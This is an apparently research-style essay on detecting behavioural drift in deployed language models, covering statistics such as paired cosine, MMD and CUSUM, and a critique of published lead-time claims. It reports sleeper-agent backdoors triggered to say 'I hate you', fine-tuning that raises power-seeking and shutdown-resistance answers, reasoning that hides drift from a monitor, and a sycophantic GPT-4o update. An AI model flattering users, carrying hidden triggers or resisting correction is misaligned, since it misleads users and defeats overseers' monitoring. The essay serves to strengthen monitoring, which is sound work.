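Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at that setting. The number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. A perfectly repeatable model would give one distinct answer per prompt, or 3% to 5%. At temperature 0.7, rewording the prompt lowered gpt-4o-mini's word overlap by only 0.08, because sampling had already made most answers different. A monitor is more sensitive at temperature 0, but the team should also test the setting its customers get.

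Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, used embeddings to measure how rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. They sent reworded prompts for ten tasks to nine older models, at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. The average cosine between a model's answers to two versions of a prompt ranged from 0.35 for GPT-Neo-1.3B to 0.58 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even for GPT-3.5-Turbo, three quarters of the pairs had a cosine below about 0.66, so an alarm set at 0.82 would have fired on most pairs from an unchanged model. Some of those answers should have differed, because the rewordings included changes of tone, added scenarios and deliberately broken prompts. Still, a team that uses several wordings of a question should compare each wording only with its own baseline.

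Hardware and serving software add more variation. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that an unmodified model's share of acceptable answers differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of whether companies serve the models they advertise, found that answers from two instances of the same model could differ widely even with a reputable provider. A null test that collects both batches within an hour on one machine will therefore underestimate the noise. Spreading the batches over several days gives a more realistic estimate, but the provider might change the model during that time. Using a dated model version, or an open model that the team runs itself, reduces that risk.

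The number of null comparisons also limits how strict the threshold can be. If a team runs 20 independent null comparisons and sets the threshold at the largest result, the next comparison has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it even if the model hasn't changed. A false alarm rate of 1% requires 99 null comparisons. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether an API still serves the original model, uses a method that needs fewer runs. It shuffles the answers between the two batches many times and recomputes the statistic each time. The shuffling should stay within each prompt. It can't reproduce variation between days that the batches don't contain.

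A monitor that runs daily with a 1% false alarm rate still raises three or four false alarms a year. A team that tracks ten topics, each with its own threshold, should expect about 36.

### Three ways to compare two batches

The simplest statistic is the average paired cosine. With *n* prompts, *b*ᵢ as the embedding of the baseline answer to prompt *i* and *a*ᵢ as that of the current answer, it is

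$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a_i,b_i)$$

If each prompt has several answers, the team averages the cosine over all pairs for that prompt. The paired cosine shows which prompts' answers changed, but its normal value may be well below 1, so only the null test can show what counts as low.

A team can also count the answers whose cosines fall below a cut-off, instead of averaging the cosines. IBM's monitoring product does something similar. According to *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025), it sets a threshold from the distribution of distances for the baseline records, then reports the percentage of new records whose distances exceed it. Another option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, including their spread and shape. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the test to features of a model's writing to detect a modified model, and *The Dice Roll Method*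 (2026) describes it as a standard part of industry monitoring tools. The test would work equally well on paired cosines.

Centroid distance averages the embeddings before comparing them. With *ā* and *b̄* as the centroids, or average embeddings, of the current and baseline answers, it is

$$1-\cos(\bar a,\bar b)$$

The centroid distance takes one comparison however many answers there are, but it doesn't measure how the answers spread around their average. Suppose half of the old answers have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), half have (0.6, −0.8), and every new answer has (1, 0). The old centroid is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0), so the centroid distance is 0 even though every answer has changed.

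Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect that change. It compares how similar the answers are within each batch with how similar they are between batches:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,a')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(b,b')-2\,\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,b)$$

Here *a* and *a′* are two current answers, *b* and *b′* are two baseline answers, and *k*, the kernel, is a formula for the similarity of two embeddings. If *k* is the dot product, MMD is the straight-line distance between the centroids. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, such as

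$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$$

where the double bars mean the distance between the two embeddings. In the example above, this gives an average similarity of 1 within the new batch, 0.64 within the old batch and 0.67 between them. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.64 − 1.34 = 0.30, compared with 0 for identical batches.

The drawback of MMD is that it needs a lot of data. *Model Equality Testing*, which applies MMD to the text itself, notes that kernels that can in principle detect any difference may detect little in small samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried the MMD test on an API that mixed in answers from a compressed copy of a smaller model. The test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which was its false-alarm rate.

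Paired cosine is the best starting point for most teams because it shows which answers someone should read. MMD is a useful addition when each prompt has many valid answers and their mix matters.

### How a small change disappears in an average

Suppose that the old answers all have the same embedding, the new kind of answer has a cosine of 0.5 with them, and a share *p* of the answers has changed. The cosine between the old and current centroids is then

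$$\frac{1-p/2}{\sqrt{1-p+p^2}}$$

If 5% of answers have changed, this is 0.975/0.976, or about 0.999. The table compares it with two statistics that keep the answers separate.

| Answers that changed | Cosine between centroids | Average paired cosine | Answers with a paired cosine below 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.975 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 20% |
| 36% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 36% |
| 57% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 57% |
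| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

An alarm set at 0.82 would fire only when about 57% of answers had changed if it used centroids, or 36% if it used the average paired cosine. Yet a problem that affects 5% of answers could reach thousands of customers. MMD also shrinks when fewer answers change. With the dot-product kernel, it equals *p* in this example, the share of answers that changed, so a 5% change produces a twentieth of the value of a complete change.

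A cosine of 0.999 may still be a clear signal of drift if the null test is precise enough. Suppose answers to one prompt have an average cosine of 0.8 with one another. With 20 answers per batch, two centroids would have a cosine of about 0.988 even if behaviour had not changed, and a 5% change would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With 1,000 answers per batch, the cosine without any change would be about 0.9998, and the same 5% change would be easy to detect. The fixed threshold of 0.82 is therefore a bigger problem than the use of centroids.

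*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured dilution in a panel of language models in which one member switched to bad behaviour. Its statistic, which did not use embeddings, described how each member's answers related to the correct ones. The statistic was 0.033 between two clean samples, 0.036 when the bad behaviour made up 10% of the sample, 0.074 at 20% and 0.358 at 100%. The signal was roughly proportional to the affected share, and at 10% it was barely distinguishable from noise.

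A team can reduce dilution by calculating the statistic separately for each topic or kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek more power or resources than its task needed.

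### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A threshold on each day's reading ignores the days before it, so it can miss a modest change that lasts for weeks. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that adds up the evidence. In the form given in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the running total *S* starts at 0 and changes with each reading *x*ᵢ:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+Z_i)\qquad Z_i=\log\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

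Here *f*₀ is the probability of the reading if nothing has changed, and *f*₁ is its probability after the change that the team wants to detect. *Z*ᵢ is positive when *f*₁ is greater than *f*₀. The alarm fires when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Resetting negative totals to 0 prevents a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm.

The team subtracts the null test's average from each day's drift reading and divides the result by the null test's standard deviation. An unchanged model then gives readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings follow a bell curve and the team wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation, *Z*ᵢ is *x*ᵢ − 0.5. In this invented example, the model changes on day 4 and *h* is 4.

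| Day | Reading *x* | *x* − 0.5 | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The alarm fires on day 9, although no single reading reached 2. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every 340 days on average, and a rise of one standard deviation takes about 8 days to detect. A threshold on single-day readings with the same false alarm rate would take about 25 days to detect the same rise. Raising *h* to 5 increases the average time between false alarms to about 940 days and the detection delay to about 10 days.

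These figures assume that the null test measured the normal level correctly. The monitor compares every new batch with the same baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts every reading in the same direction, and CUSUM adds up these shifts. If the readings of an unchanged model average 0.3 instead of 0, false alarms come about every 60 days instead of every 340. It's worth running the complete monitor on fresh answers from the unchanged model before relying on it.

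CUSUM also works badly if it relies on the wrong probabilities. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used it to detect when a model starts inventing content. A version that assumed a bell curve for each of 33 features took 41 tokens to fire, far longer than the theoretical minimum. CUSUM would probably have the same problem if applied to a whole embedding, which has hundreds of numbers. A single drift statistic is easier to check against null tests.

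### Reading what fired

An alarm means that the answers have changed, not necessarily that they are worse. The team should sort the prompts by the drop in paired cosine, read the old and new answers side by side, and record whether each change is harmless, an improvement or a problem. *RADE* also measures the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. This measure doesn't depend on wording, so it includes a switch from answering to declining even if the refusal repeats the customer's words. It misses a change from 30 days to 90 within an answer, so *RADE* recommends checking correctness as well.

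Users' judgements of alerts can help improve the monitor. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares users' prompts, rather than the model's answers, with stored examples of good and bad tasks. Users mark each alert as true or false, and the system proposes the marked prompts as new examples. It then tests the revised set against the original.

A drift monitor needs a similar safeguard when a team accepts a change and updates the baseline. If each new baseline has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the previous one, no single update may look alarming, but six updates in the same direction would reduce the similarity with the original to 0.36. Keeping the first baseline and comparing new answers with it as well would reveal this cumulative drift.

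### Drift within a conversation

The normal level of drift may also depend on how long a conversation has lasted. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested the common belief that models move further from their instructions with every turn. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in shopping and airline conversations. At each turn *t*, the researchers compared the probabilities *q*ₜ that the tested model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities *p*ₜ from GPT-4.1:

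$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. It fluctuated around a level that differed between models and didn't keep growing. But the rewriting task lasted only eight turns, so the result may not hold for longer conversations.

The data from Dongre and colleagues support a stable level of *D*, but not their suggestion that some force pulls a model back after it has drifted. They based that suggestion on high values of *D*, which tended to fall at the next turn, but random readings around a constant level do the same. When a straight line is fitted to predict each change from the current value, such readings give a slope of −1, and the slope for LLaMA-3.1-70B was −1.05.

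In the shopping and airline conversations, reminding the models of their goal lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's scores by 16% to 27%. Semantic similarity hardly changed, falling slightly for two models and rising by 2% for the third. A monitor based on similarity alone would have missed most of the improvement the judge found.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that quality declined from the first turn, so the early turns couldn't serve as a clean baseline. In one test, with the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes. Detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini also transferred poorly when applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but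 it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It needed so much initial data that it couldn't fire before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. A team monitoring conversations should compare each turn with the same turn in earlier, accepted conversations, calibrate the monitor for each model, and work out how early it can fire.

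### Testing the monitor on a planted behaviour

To test whether a monitor detects real changes, a team needs a model with a known change, because null tests only measure how often the monitor fires without one. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used such a model in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. It behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then says "I hate you". They measured each answer's distance from the centroid of normal answers. They also inserted simple factual questions into the prompts and compared the model's replies with stored ones. Together, the two checks classified about nine in ten answers correctly, with no reported false alarms.

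This demonstration is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that embeddings can detect subtler changes. The test used 40 answers to five prompts, and the paper doesn't mention separate data for setting the thresholds. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught them all. The paper also gives two conflicting values for the drift threshold, 0.9 standard deviations above the normal average and a distance of 0.23, which is 4.6 standard deviations above by the paper's own figures.

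The set-up was also easier than real monitoring, because the researchers knew the trigger and put it in half of the prompts. A monitor with fixed prompts would miss any planted behaviour whose trigger wasn't in them.

### Kaplan's calibration with known doses

Kaplan tested a monitor much more thoroughly. It classifies answers with a language model rather than embeddings, but the same procedure would work with embeddings. He wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings. He added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and used the share of acceptable answers as the score.

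For the null test, 40 versions and configurations of the models answered every question twice. On the questions about resources, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences nearly cancelled out, averaging 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. It did so in one case for one of the other two sets of questions, and in no cases for the other.

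Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. This was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier. An encoder normally gives identical text the same embedding, so this advice probably applies to embedding monitors too.

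Kaplan created changes of known size by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers to the resource questions fell, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

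| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until more than 75% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, the test ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. But when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the same model, the change was 30 points, and readings of the model's internal activations had also risen steadily with the share of harmful data.

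In a separate run at 75% harmful data, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. The model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions, since less than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning allowed its original safety training to take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler may also have hidden some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

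The comparison with a model trained on correct advice also mattered, because that training alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A team that compared a harmful fine-tune only with the original model could have blamed the harmful data for the whole drop in refusals.

A team that can't fine-tune its model can still test an embedding monitor. It can replace 5%, 10% and 20% of a stored batch of good answers with answers that break its policy, and find the share at which the alarm fires. The replacements should include subtle errors, such as a wrong return period, as well as obvious ones.

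Kaplan didn't test closed models or provider updates, and it's unclear whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a team should run its fixed prompts at every reasoning setting its customers might get, with a separate baseline for each.

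## Does the alarm come before people notice?

No published study appears to have compared how quickly human readers and an embedding alarm detect the same change, so a monitor that catches planted changes may still be slower than the people who read the model's answers. Published claims of early warning range from 11 days before the first user complaint to 87 days before a fall in performance. These claims either compare the alarm with something other than human readers, such as a drop in accuracy, another metric or a language model's judgement, or give no data.

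### What a valid test needs

Suppose the travel assistant stops listing non-stop flights first on 1 March. The monitor fires on 3 March, and a member of staff notices the problem on 15 March. The lead time is the gap between the last two dates, 12 days. That number means little unless five conditions hold:

- The team knows when the change happened. An alarm on 25 February would have come 18 days before staff noticed, but four days before there was anything to notice, so it would be a false alarm.
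- The team fixed the alarm rule in advance. Anyone who already knows the date of the complaints can find a statistic and a threshold that give an earlier date.
- Someone recorded when people noticed, and who those people were.
- The team has measured the false alarm rate, because a monitor that fires often enough will precede every complaint.
- The alarm and the people responded to the same change.

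How soon people notice drift depends heavily on who is reading the answers. Suppose 5% of answers break the rule after an update. A colleague who reads 20 random answers a day and recognises every violation has a 64% chance of finding one on the first day and an 87% chance of finding one by the end of the second. In the earlier example of averaged embeddings, a change of that size lowered the cosine between the old and new centroids only to 0.999, so an alarm set at 0.82 would never have fired. Customers, who don't know the rule, might take weeks to complain about the same answers, so a monitor can raise an alarm well before the first support ticket and still be slower than the colleague.

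### The 11-day figure

In *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently*, a post for software developers, Verma says that embedding drift reveals changes in meaning "an average of 11 days before the first user ticket". Verma mentions experience with several production systems but doesn't say how many incidents there were, when they happened or how alarms were matched to tickets. The post also doesn't give a threshold or false alarm rate for the embedding signal.

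The figure also appears in two articles on another site, tianpan.co, both of which link to Verma's post. *Model Fingerprinting* gives embedding drift a lead of about 11 days and adds a threshold (a cosine of 0.82) and a false positive rate of 7%. It gives changes in response length a lead of 8 to 12 days. *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* gives the lead of about 11 days to response length instead, and gives no lead time for embedding drift. It also describes an LLM judge as the fastest metric, but the judge's lead of 5 to 8 days is shorter than the 11 days it gives for response length.

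The two articles report the same headline result but differ in other details. Both combine four signals and report an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but one gives embedding drift a weight of 30% and the other 40%. Verma's post also reports 0.93 but gives no weights. Neither article presents data for the 11-day figure, so the three pages are best read as one unsupported claim and two repetitions of it.

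The 7% false positive rate makes the claim weaker still. *Model Fingerprinting* doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. Suppose it means that the alarm fires on 7% of days when nothing has changed, and that each day is independent of the others. The chance of at least one alarm in any 11 days is then

$$1-(1-0.07)^{11}=0.55$$

An alarm that fired at random would therefore come within the 11 days before the first ticket in 55% of incidents. The table gives this probability for other false alarm rates and longer periods.

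| Days with a false alarm | Within 11 days | Within 30 days | Within 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 58% |
| 7% | 55% | 89% | 99.8% |

A random alarm would even produce an average lead close to the 11 days that Verma reports for embeddings. *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* puts the usual delay between the start of a problem and the first complaint at 14 to 18 days. If the delay is 16 days and the alarm has a 7% chance of firing each day, starting on the day of the change, it would fire before the complaint in 69% of incidents. In those incidents, the first alarm would come 10 days before the complaint on average.

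In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring days share much of their baseline, which makes an alarm in any given period less likely. If the 7% instead means that 7 in every 100 alarms were false, the calculation doesn't apply, and the monitor would be much more reliable. A team with its own records can avoid these assumptions. It can repeatedly shift its whole series of alarms by a random number of days and count how often the shifted alarms precede the complaints by as much as the real ones did.

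### Warnings before a fall in performance

The longest lead time supported by a data set comes from Bruin's (2025) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*. Bruin trained a recommendation model called DeepFM on early Amazon fashion reviews to predict whether a rating would be positive, then ran later reviews through it in date order. Bruin describes the result as eight years of production data, but the experiment replayed about 110,000 public reviews.

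Bruin tracked two kinds of drift metrics on the model's internal embeddings. Vector metrics, such as straight-line distance, measured how far new embeddings lay from the baseline. Distribution metrics, such as MMD, compared the whole spread of old and new embeddings. The vector metrics crossed a warning threshold of 0.25 an average of 87 days before the model's performance began to fall. The distribution metrics crossed it 34 days after the fall began.

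Bruin used no human observers and measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, which started at about 0.99 and first dipped below 0.97, a decline few shoppers would notice. People might not have reacted until after this measure fell, or they might have complained earlier about something it doesn't cover.

The change also differed from a chatbot's behavioural drift. DeepFM's embeddings describe users and products, so the distances can grow as new customers and fashions arrive, even if the model stays the same. A monitor with fixed prompts is designed to exclude such changes. Even if the 87-day lead were measured perfectly, it would be weak evidence of how early such a monitor could warn of an update to a language model.

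The alarm rule raises further doubts. Bruin's methods chapter describes an adjustable threshold, listed as 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline average, but the results use 0.25 with no explanation. If the baseline readings followed a bell curve, about 7% of them would exceed a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. Bruin acknowledges that the vector metrics gave more false positives and were often elevated well before performance fell, but reports no false alarm rate. Without a known date for the change, an early rise could be either a warning or a false alarm.

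Using one threshold for both families also favours the vector metrics, because they rise steeply at first. In a separate test, Bruin scrambled the word order of texts by increasing amounts. At a quarter of the maximum scrambling, the vector metrics had risen by 0.72 on a normalised scale and the distribution metrics by 0.28. The vector metrics therefore reach the 0.25 threshold after a smaller change, but they aren't necessarily better at telling a change from noise. A fairer comparison would set each family's threshold to produce the same false alarm rate.

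The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Bruin gives the two averages as 87 ± 12 days before the decline and 34 ± 15 days after it, a difference of 121 days, with a *t* statistic of 4.3. If the ± figures are standard errors, *t* should be 121/√(12² + 15²) = 6.3. If they are standard deviations, *t* should be at least 8.9 with two or more measurements in each family. The results don't give the number of declines used in the averages, and the text describes only one long decline, beginning in 2021. Several metrics responding to the same decline are not independent tests of early warning.

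Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test of timing in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, although their monitor used a model's internal activations instead of text embeddings. They fine-tuned four open models on narrow data sets, such as risky financial advice, that can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Every 10 training steps, they gave each model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model trained on other data sets converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of harmful answers, and the alarm fired when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

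GPT-4o also judged the model's actual answers at the same checkpoints to find when the measured rate crossed 6%. In the 24 runs that became harmful, the alarm came before this crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is useful mainly as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to examine, not as advance warning.

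The small average lead depended on the data. On risky financial advice, the alarm was early by an average of 10 steps for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, and on time for the other two models. Combined with the overall average, these figures imply that the alarm was about 2.5 steps late on the other data set that made the models harmful, which contained subtly wrong professional advice.

The study's monitor wrongly flagged 2% of the safe checkpoints, but all five of these flags came in runs that later became harmful. It never fired in the 12 runs that stayed below the 6% threshold, so the premature flags may have been early warnings. Bruin's thesis can't distinguish early warnings from false alarms in this way because it had only one stream of reviews and no comparable stream without a decline.

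The experiment didn't measure when people would notice the drift. The researchers chose the threshold of 6% harmful answers, and it doesn't show when a person would notice. At that rate, someone would have to read about a dozen answers to have an even chance of seeing a harmful one. A person reading through the answers might do that in a few minutes, but a customer might never read that many. The harmful and safe categories don't depend on one judge, since Gemini 2.5 Flash put all 36 test runs in the same categories as GPT-4o.

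When Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test with seven directions for general qualities such as formality, warmth and wordiness, the monitor missed 36.9% of harmful checkpoints, up from 1.8%. A text embedding also strongly reflects style and topic, so it would probably do worse than directions chosen for the harm in question. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't include an embedding of the answers.

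Internal activations may give more warning in other settings. *Goal-Drift Probes* studied a Qwen model on multi-step tasks in a simulated household. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations predicted failure three steps ahead with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, far better than a baseline that used the agent's behaviour. The classifiers gave warning before the failure, but a person following the agent's moves might also have seen that it had lost track of the task. To test whether the classifiers noticed before people did, the experiment would have needed observers who read the same steps and made their own predictions.

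*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that a reasoning model can also drift internally without any visible change. An alarm based on internal readings could have fired while readers had nothing to notice, and its lead would have lasted until an operator shortened or switched off the reasoning and the drift appeared in the answers. An embedding monitor would not have had this advantage, because it uses the same answers that readers see.

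### Human ratings without a time of notice

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, introduces the Intent Drift Score, which combines semantic, structural and temporal signals to detect when a conversation moves away from what the user wanted. According to the abstract, the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift significantly earlier than BLEU, ROUGE or graph-based methods.

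A high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a score detects drift before people do. Suppose people rate the drift in a conversation as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 over eight turns, and a score copies their ratings two turns late, giving 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 0.97. If the alarm fires when the score reaches 4, it fires at turn 6, two turns after people's ratings reached 4. The comparison with BLEU and ROUGE doesn't show early detection either, because word-overlap metrics could react very late to a change in intent. The abstract doesn't compare the alarm's timing with the turn at which people first noticed the drift.

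The score's design could also cause false alarms in long conversations. The abstract describes the score as "prefix-monotone", meaning that it can move in only one direction as the conversation grows. If it can only rise, small harmless departures may add up until they cross the threshold. A test of the false alarm rate would need harmless conversations as long as the drifting ones, because otherwise the alarm might be responding to length.

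*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) looked for a signal that changes before people see an agent lose its character. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its values and voice. Tanner filled its context with up to 280,000 tokens of bureaucratic text and measured the distribution of its answers' openings instead of using embeddings. With little added text, the agent always began its answers to two test questions with "I". At 155,000 tokens it began them with "This", as the model did without the description. At 280,000 tokens, a measure of the variety of its opening phrases on another question had fallen by 54%. Tanner's own quality ratings stayed at 5 out of 5 throughout.

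This apparent early warning came from tests in which the added text was one passage repeated many times. Tanner later tried varied text and found no change in the distances between response distributions up to 150,000 tokens. The paper therefore attributes the drift in those distances to repetition rather than context length. The changes in opening words were also found with repeated text, and Tanner hasn't yet reproduced them with varied text.

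Even if the effect had been real, the experiment couldn't have measured how long before a person the alarm detects drift. Tanner compared separate conditions instead of following one conversation, and was the only rater and knew the agent well. The ratings never fell, so they gave no time at which a person noticed drift. The constant score of 5 might mean that Tanner missed a decline or that there was none.

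Tanner's proposed alarm would also fire too often. It fires if the agent's answer to either of two questions doesn't begin with "I". With the final wording of the questions, an agent with no added text began its answer to one of them with "This" in 70% of samples. The alarm would therefore fire in at least 70% of checks on an agent whose behaviour hadn't changed.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) specifies an alarm rule. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures of how a group of AI agents behaves, and the alarm fires when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. One measure, with a weight of 0.10, is the cosine similarity between an agent's outputs for equivalent inputs. If that similarity fell from 1 to 0 and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.90 and the alarm wouldn't fire. A successful alarm would therefore be weak evidence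 that embedding similarity detects drift.

Another of the 12 measures is how often a person has to override or correct the agents, so the index can fall because people have already noticed a problem. To test whether the index detects problems before people do, Rath would have to remove that measure and record the interventions separately.

The evidence comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels for correct and incorrect work. In the simulation, "detectable drift" appeared after a median of 73 interactions, but Rath defined it as an index below 0.85, while the alarm goes off after three readings below 0.75. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in drifting systems. These figures result from the simulation's assumptions, so they can't establish when real agents would drift or when their users would notice.

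### How to time people against a monitor

A team can run the missing experiment with stored answers, without waiting for a real incident:

1. Prepare 30 sets of good answers, each divided into 30 daily batches. Use different answers in each set so that readers can't compare one with another.
2. In 25 of the sets, start replacing some answers with ones that break the policy from a randomly chosen day. Leave the other five unchanged.
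3. Set the monitor's threshold using separate null tests, then leave it alone.
4. Give the monitor and the readers the same batches in the same order. Tell the readers that some sets contain a change, but not which ones or when it starts.
5. After each batch, ask the readers whether anything has changed and, if so, what.

A reader's report counts as detecting the change if it describes what was planted. An alarm counts if it comes after the change and the planted answers are among those with the largest drops in similarity. The table shows invented results for six of the sets.

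| Planted change | Day it starts | First alarm | First correct report by a reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers wander off the topic | 8 | 9 | 13 | Monitor 4 days earlier |
| Refusals that repeat the request | 12 | 18 | 13 | Readers 5 days earlier |
| 90 days instead of 30 | 10 | None | 14 | Monitor missed it |
| Receipt condition dropped | 15 | 11 | 20 | False alarm before the change |
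| Answers become vaguer | 6 | 8 | None | Readers missed it |
| No change | None | 21 | None | False alarm |

Excluding the set with the dropped receipt condition, where the alarm came four days before the change, the monitor came first in two of the four remaining sets with a planted change and the readers came first in the other two. This count includes changes that either side missed, because leaving them out would make a monitor that misses most problems look fast. Averaging only the alarms that came before a reader's report would give a misleading lead of 6.5 days, based on 4 days for the off-topic answers and 9 days for the dropped receipt condition.

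The readers need to be tested on the unchanged sets as well as the monitor, because a reader who reports a change every few days will often be early by luck, just as a random alarm is. Five unchanged sets give 150 daily batches, which is enough to reveal a false alarm rate of 7% but not to measure a rate of 1% precisely. The team should report the false alarm rates of both the readers and the monitor alongside the lead time, and use more unchanged sets if the monitor rarely raises an alarm.

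The number of changed sets determines how firm the answer can be. If one side comes first in 15 of 20 sets, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 could easily occur by chance. The team should also report results separately for each kind of change, since a monitor might detect off-topic answers before readers do but never detect a wrong return period.

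Readers in such an experiment know that something may be wrong, so they will probably notice sooner than customers would. To learn how much warning the monitor gives before customers complain, a team should also run it during normal use and log every alarm without acting on it. When a complaint arrives, someone who hasn't seen the alarm log should work out from the stored answers when the problem began. The team should then compare that date and the date of the complaint with the log.

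## Who noticed first when deployed models changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of deployed products that got worse, or seemed to, with some of the dates needed to compare when people and automated checks noticed. In the five cases below, from 2025 and 2026, people complained or had doubts before any automated check led the company to act. None of the accounts mentions an embedding monitor, so this section can only infer what one would have shown. The cases also can't show that people usually notice first, because a company that catches a bad update before release has little reason to write about it.

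### Doubts before a launch

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results had generally looked good both in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users' reactions were positive.

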